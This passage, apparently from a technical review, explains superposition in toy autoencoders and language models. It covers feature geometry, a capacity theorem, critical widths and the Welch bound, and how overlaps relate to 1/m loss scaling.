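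The shapes also change when features differ in sparsity or are correlated. With five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the best solution was a regular pentagon. Making one feature denser pushed the other four away from it. Making it sparser drew them closer, until the pentagon abruptly changed to two antipodal pairs and the fifth feature was no longer represented. Features that tended to occur together took perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

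### Codes that use the whole budget

Scherlis and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all these shapes and many less regular ones. If the capacities add up to m, the represented features fall into blocks. Features in different blocks are perpendicular, and within a block each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length:

C_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ

The constant λ can differ from block to block. The capacities in a block add up to the number of dimensions it spans, which is a whole number.

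A short proof starts from the earlier result that the total capacity is m only if every feature's capacity equals its leverage. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality behind that result must then be an equality, which requires

W Wᵀ W_i = λ_i W_i

Each embedding vector is therefore an eigenvector of W Wᵀ. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular when their eigenvalues differ, so features with different λ_i can't overlap. Substituting the equation into the capacity formula gives C_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ_i. Ivanov and colleagues present the theorem in terms of these eigenvectors. Features with the same eigenvalue may still split into smaller perpendicular blocks, as three antipodal pairs of equal length do.

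The theorem holds whatever the loss or output function, but it leaves the size of the blocks open. Two codes for four features in two dimensions show why the size matters:

| Code | Neuron | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small blocks | A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small blocks | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One large block | A | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| One large block | B | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

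Every feature has capacity 1/2 in both codes. Each neuron responds to two features in the code with two small blocks, but to three in the code with one large block, and no rotation of the latter code can reduce this number. A neuron fails to respond to a feature only if the feature's vector is perpendicular to the neuron's axis, and in two dimensions at most one of these four vectors can be perpendicular to a given axis.

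The gap in features per neuron widens as the model grows. Sixty features in 30 dimensions can form 30 antipodal pairs, with two features per neuron. If they instead form one block and their vectors have no special alignment, each neuron's axis can be perpendicular to at most 29 of them, so every neuron responds to at least 31.

Small blocks allow each neuron to respond to few features but don't guarantee it. Rotating the code doesn't change the original autoencoder's loss, so something else, such as an activation function on the hidden layer, has to align the blocks with the neurons.

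### Why the two toy models differ

Scherlis and colleagues note that the autoencoder often forms many small blocks when features are equally important, while their quadratic network puts all its shared features into one large block. They attribute this difference to the lengths of the vectors. A large block allows any division of capacity but fixes all the lengths up to a common factor, which doesn't harm the quadratic network but may be too restrictive for the autoencoder. Small blocks can each have their own scale, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number.

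In the quadratic network, the expected loss depends only on the features' lengths and capacities, so if six equally important features share three dimensions, three antipodal pairs have exactly the same loss as one large block. With unequal importances, a large block can become unavoidable. In the earlier example, where one feature had importance 0.5 and the other five had importance 1, the best capacities were 0.12 for the less important feature and 0.58 for each of the others. These capacities add up to a whole number only when all six are included, so the features can't split into smaller blocks.

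Length is a less convincing explanation for the autoencoder, because one large block can also give equally important features the same length. The output ReLU is a more direct explanation. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. Vectors with no positive dot products always split into perpendicular groups, and each group has at most one more vector than it has dimensions. Antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra all reach that limit. In 30 dimensions, ten tetrahedra hold 40 features, 15 triangles hold 45, and 30 pairs hold 60. Pentagons and antiprisms hold more, but some of their vectors have positive dot products with each other.

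Larger groups hold fewer features per dimension but cause smaller errors when features occur together. With vectors of length 1 and no bias, two features in the same group that are both active with size 1 produce a total squared error of 2 in an antipodal pair, 1/2 in a triangle and 2/9 in a tetrahedron. This may be why the networks packed fewer features into each dimension when the data was denser.

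### Ten thousand features

The regular shapes don't appear in much larger networks, even with the same loss and output function. In the autoencoders that Guo and colleagues trained on 10,000 features, the share of features represented rose continuously to 100 per cent as the network became wider.

Their approximation shows where the critical width comes from. Let f be the share of features the network represents and E the average number of active features. For their data, the loss relative to a network that always outputs zero is roughly

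1 − f + f² E log(n/E)/(2m)

The part 1 − f comes from ignored features. The last term comes from interference, and it grows with the square of f because each added feature both receives interference and causes it. The loss is lowest at

f = m/(E log(n/E))

until f reaches 1 at the critical width, m = E log(n/E). Below this width, the loss falls slowly as the network gets wider. Above it, the loss is proportional to 1/m.

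With E = 50 and n = 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of about 265. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large, sparse systems, and in the trained networks all features were represented at widths of 350 and above. At the predicted critical width, representing every feature halves the loss relative to always outputting zero. Antipodal pairs could hold at most 530 of the 10,000 features at that width. Even if they reproduced those features perfectly, they would lower the loss by only about 5 per cent.

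To examine the overlaps, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all embedding vectors had the same length. Once all features were represented, it behaved almost exactly like the original. Its average squared overlap, measured between vectors rescaled to length 1, reached the smallest possible value,

(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

This limit is called the Welch bound. Random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, which is almost the same as the bound when the number of features, n, is much larger than m. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.0009 and the random average is 0.001. A simpler variant of the model kept its random starting directions and learned only one length and one bias, shared by all features. Its loss followed the same trend with width.

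The interference at each output was also close to Gaussian in the narrower networks, which suggests that each feature overlaps slightly with very many others, as in one large block, rather than strongly with a few. The size of the blocks therefore depends on the network's scale as well as its output function. No rotation of such a code would produce neurons that respond to only a few features.

One remaining effect of the ReLU was a lopsided distribution of interference when m was a larger share of n, with fewer of the large positive values that get past the bias. The lopsidedness disappeared as m/n approached zero. In the smallest networks, the same tendency toward negative interference produces antipodal pairs.

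The division into two phases also depends on features being fairly similar. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the rarest were the last to gain sizeable vectors, so the critical width increased. More frequent features also took up a larger share of the hidden space. With very unequal frequencies, vector lengths varied continuously, with no clear line between represented and ignored features. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other losses and architectures.

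### Overlaps in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares language models, which learn to predict the next token with cross-entropy, with squared-error autoencoders. The autoencoders had an output ReLU, up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and one active feature on average. To make the networks represent every feature, Liu and colleagues changed the training rule to pull the length of each feature's vector towards 1. The loss was then roughly proportional to 1/m for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. When they shrank the weights instead, the networks represented only about m features, and the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred.

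Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters. The last matrix in these models has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes a token's score from the dot product of its row with the hidden state. They treated the tokens as features and the rows as the features' embedding vectors. No row had a length near zero, so every token was represented, although the vocabularies have far more tokens than the hidden layers have dimensions. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, but the data was too noisy to fit a line.

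They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L_0

with the same C and a throughout and a separate constant L_0 for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlap result is weak evidence about how the vectors are arranged. For 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be below 0.00128, and random vectors average 0.00130. A value near 1/m therefore shows that the rows are spread fairly evenly over the hidden space, but an untrained matrix would give a similar value. A code that divided the 768 dimensions into 384 perpendicular planes, each with about 130 tokens evenly spaced around a circle, would also be at the lower limit. The average can't distinguish small blocks from one large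 one, or show which loss produced the code.

The loss result is more informative because it concerns performance, but it needs an argument connecting cross-entropy to squared overlaps. Liu and colleagues consider a hidden state of length 1 that points exactly along the correct token's row. They expand the cross-entropy in powers of the overlaps, which works if the overlaps are small. The first-order part reflects similarities between tokens in the data, which they assume don't depend on width. The second-order part is proportional to the sum of squared overlaps, and therefore to 1/m.

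This works only if the rows stay about the same length as the width changes. With longer rows, cross-entropy could approach zero in this example at any width, just as it did for features around a circle. Liu and colleagues argue that row length is limited because a sentence often has several plausible continuations, and they found that the average length varied little with model size. The 1/m law therefore applies to cross-entropy with limited row lengths. Their approximation also requires the rows to be long enough. With 50,000 tokens and no overlaps, the correct token gets a probability above one half only if its row is longer than about 11.

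Wider language models also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that process the text contribute to the loss. They suggest that this contribution may shrink at a similar rate if designers balance width and depth well, but did not measure it. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because many components perform the same task and their noise averages out. They think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary.

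Liu and colleagues had to modify training to make the autoencoders represent even the rare features, while ordinary training was enough for the language models. They suggest that cross-entropy may be the reason, because a rare token whose vector points away from the others gets a lower score when it is not the correct token. If so, the loss helps determine which features get a vector, even if the average overlap between vectors looks the same.

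There is some evidence that narrow language models drop features. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sarkar and Deka on small models trained to imitate a larger one. When the small models were narrower than a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), their loss did not fall below a floor that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

Tokens may also be a poor stand-in for the features inside a language model. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which some quantities varied along curved surfaces and some concepts took up several dimensions, so a single vector per feature doesn't describe them. They advise interpreting any observed shape together with the training objective and the features' statistics.

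The signs of the overlaps might be more informative than their average size, because the large squared-error autoencoders differed from random codes mainly in having fewer large positive overlaps. But Liu and colleagues recorded only absolute values. Even with the signs, the comparison would be difficult, because tokens that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", tend to have positive overlaps for reasons unrelated to a ReLU.
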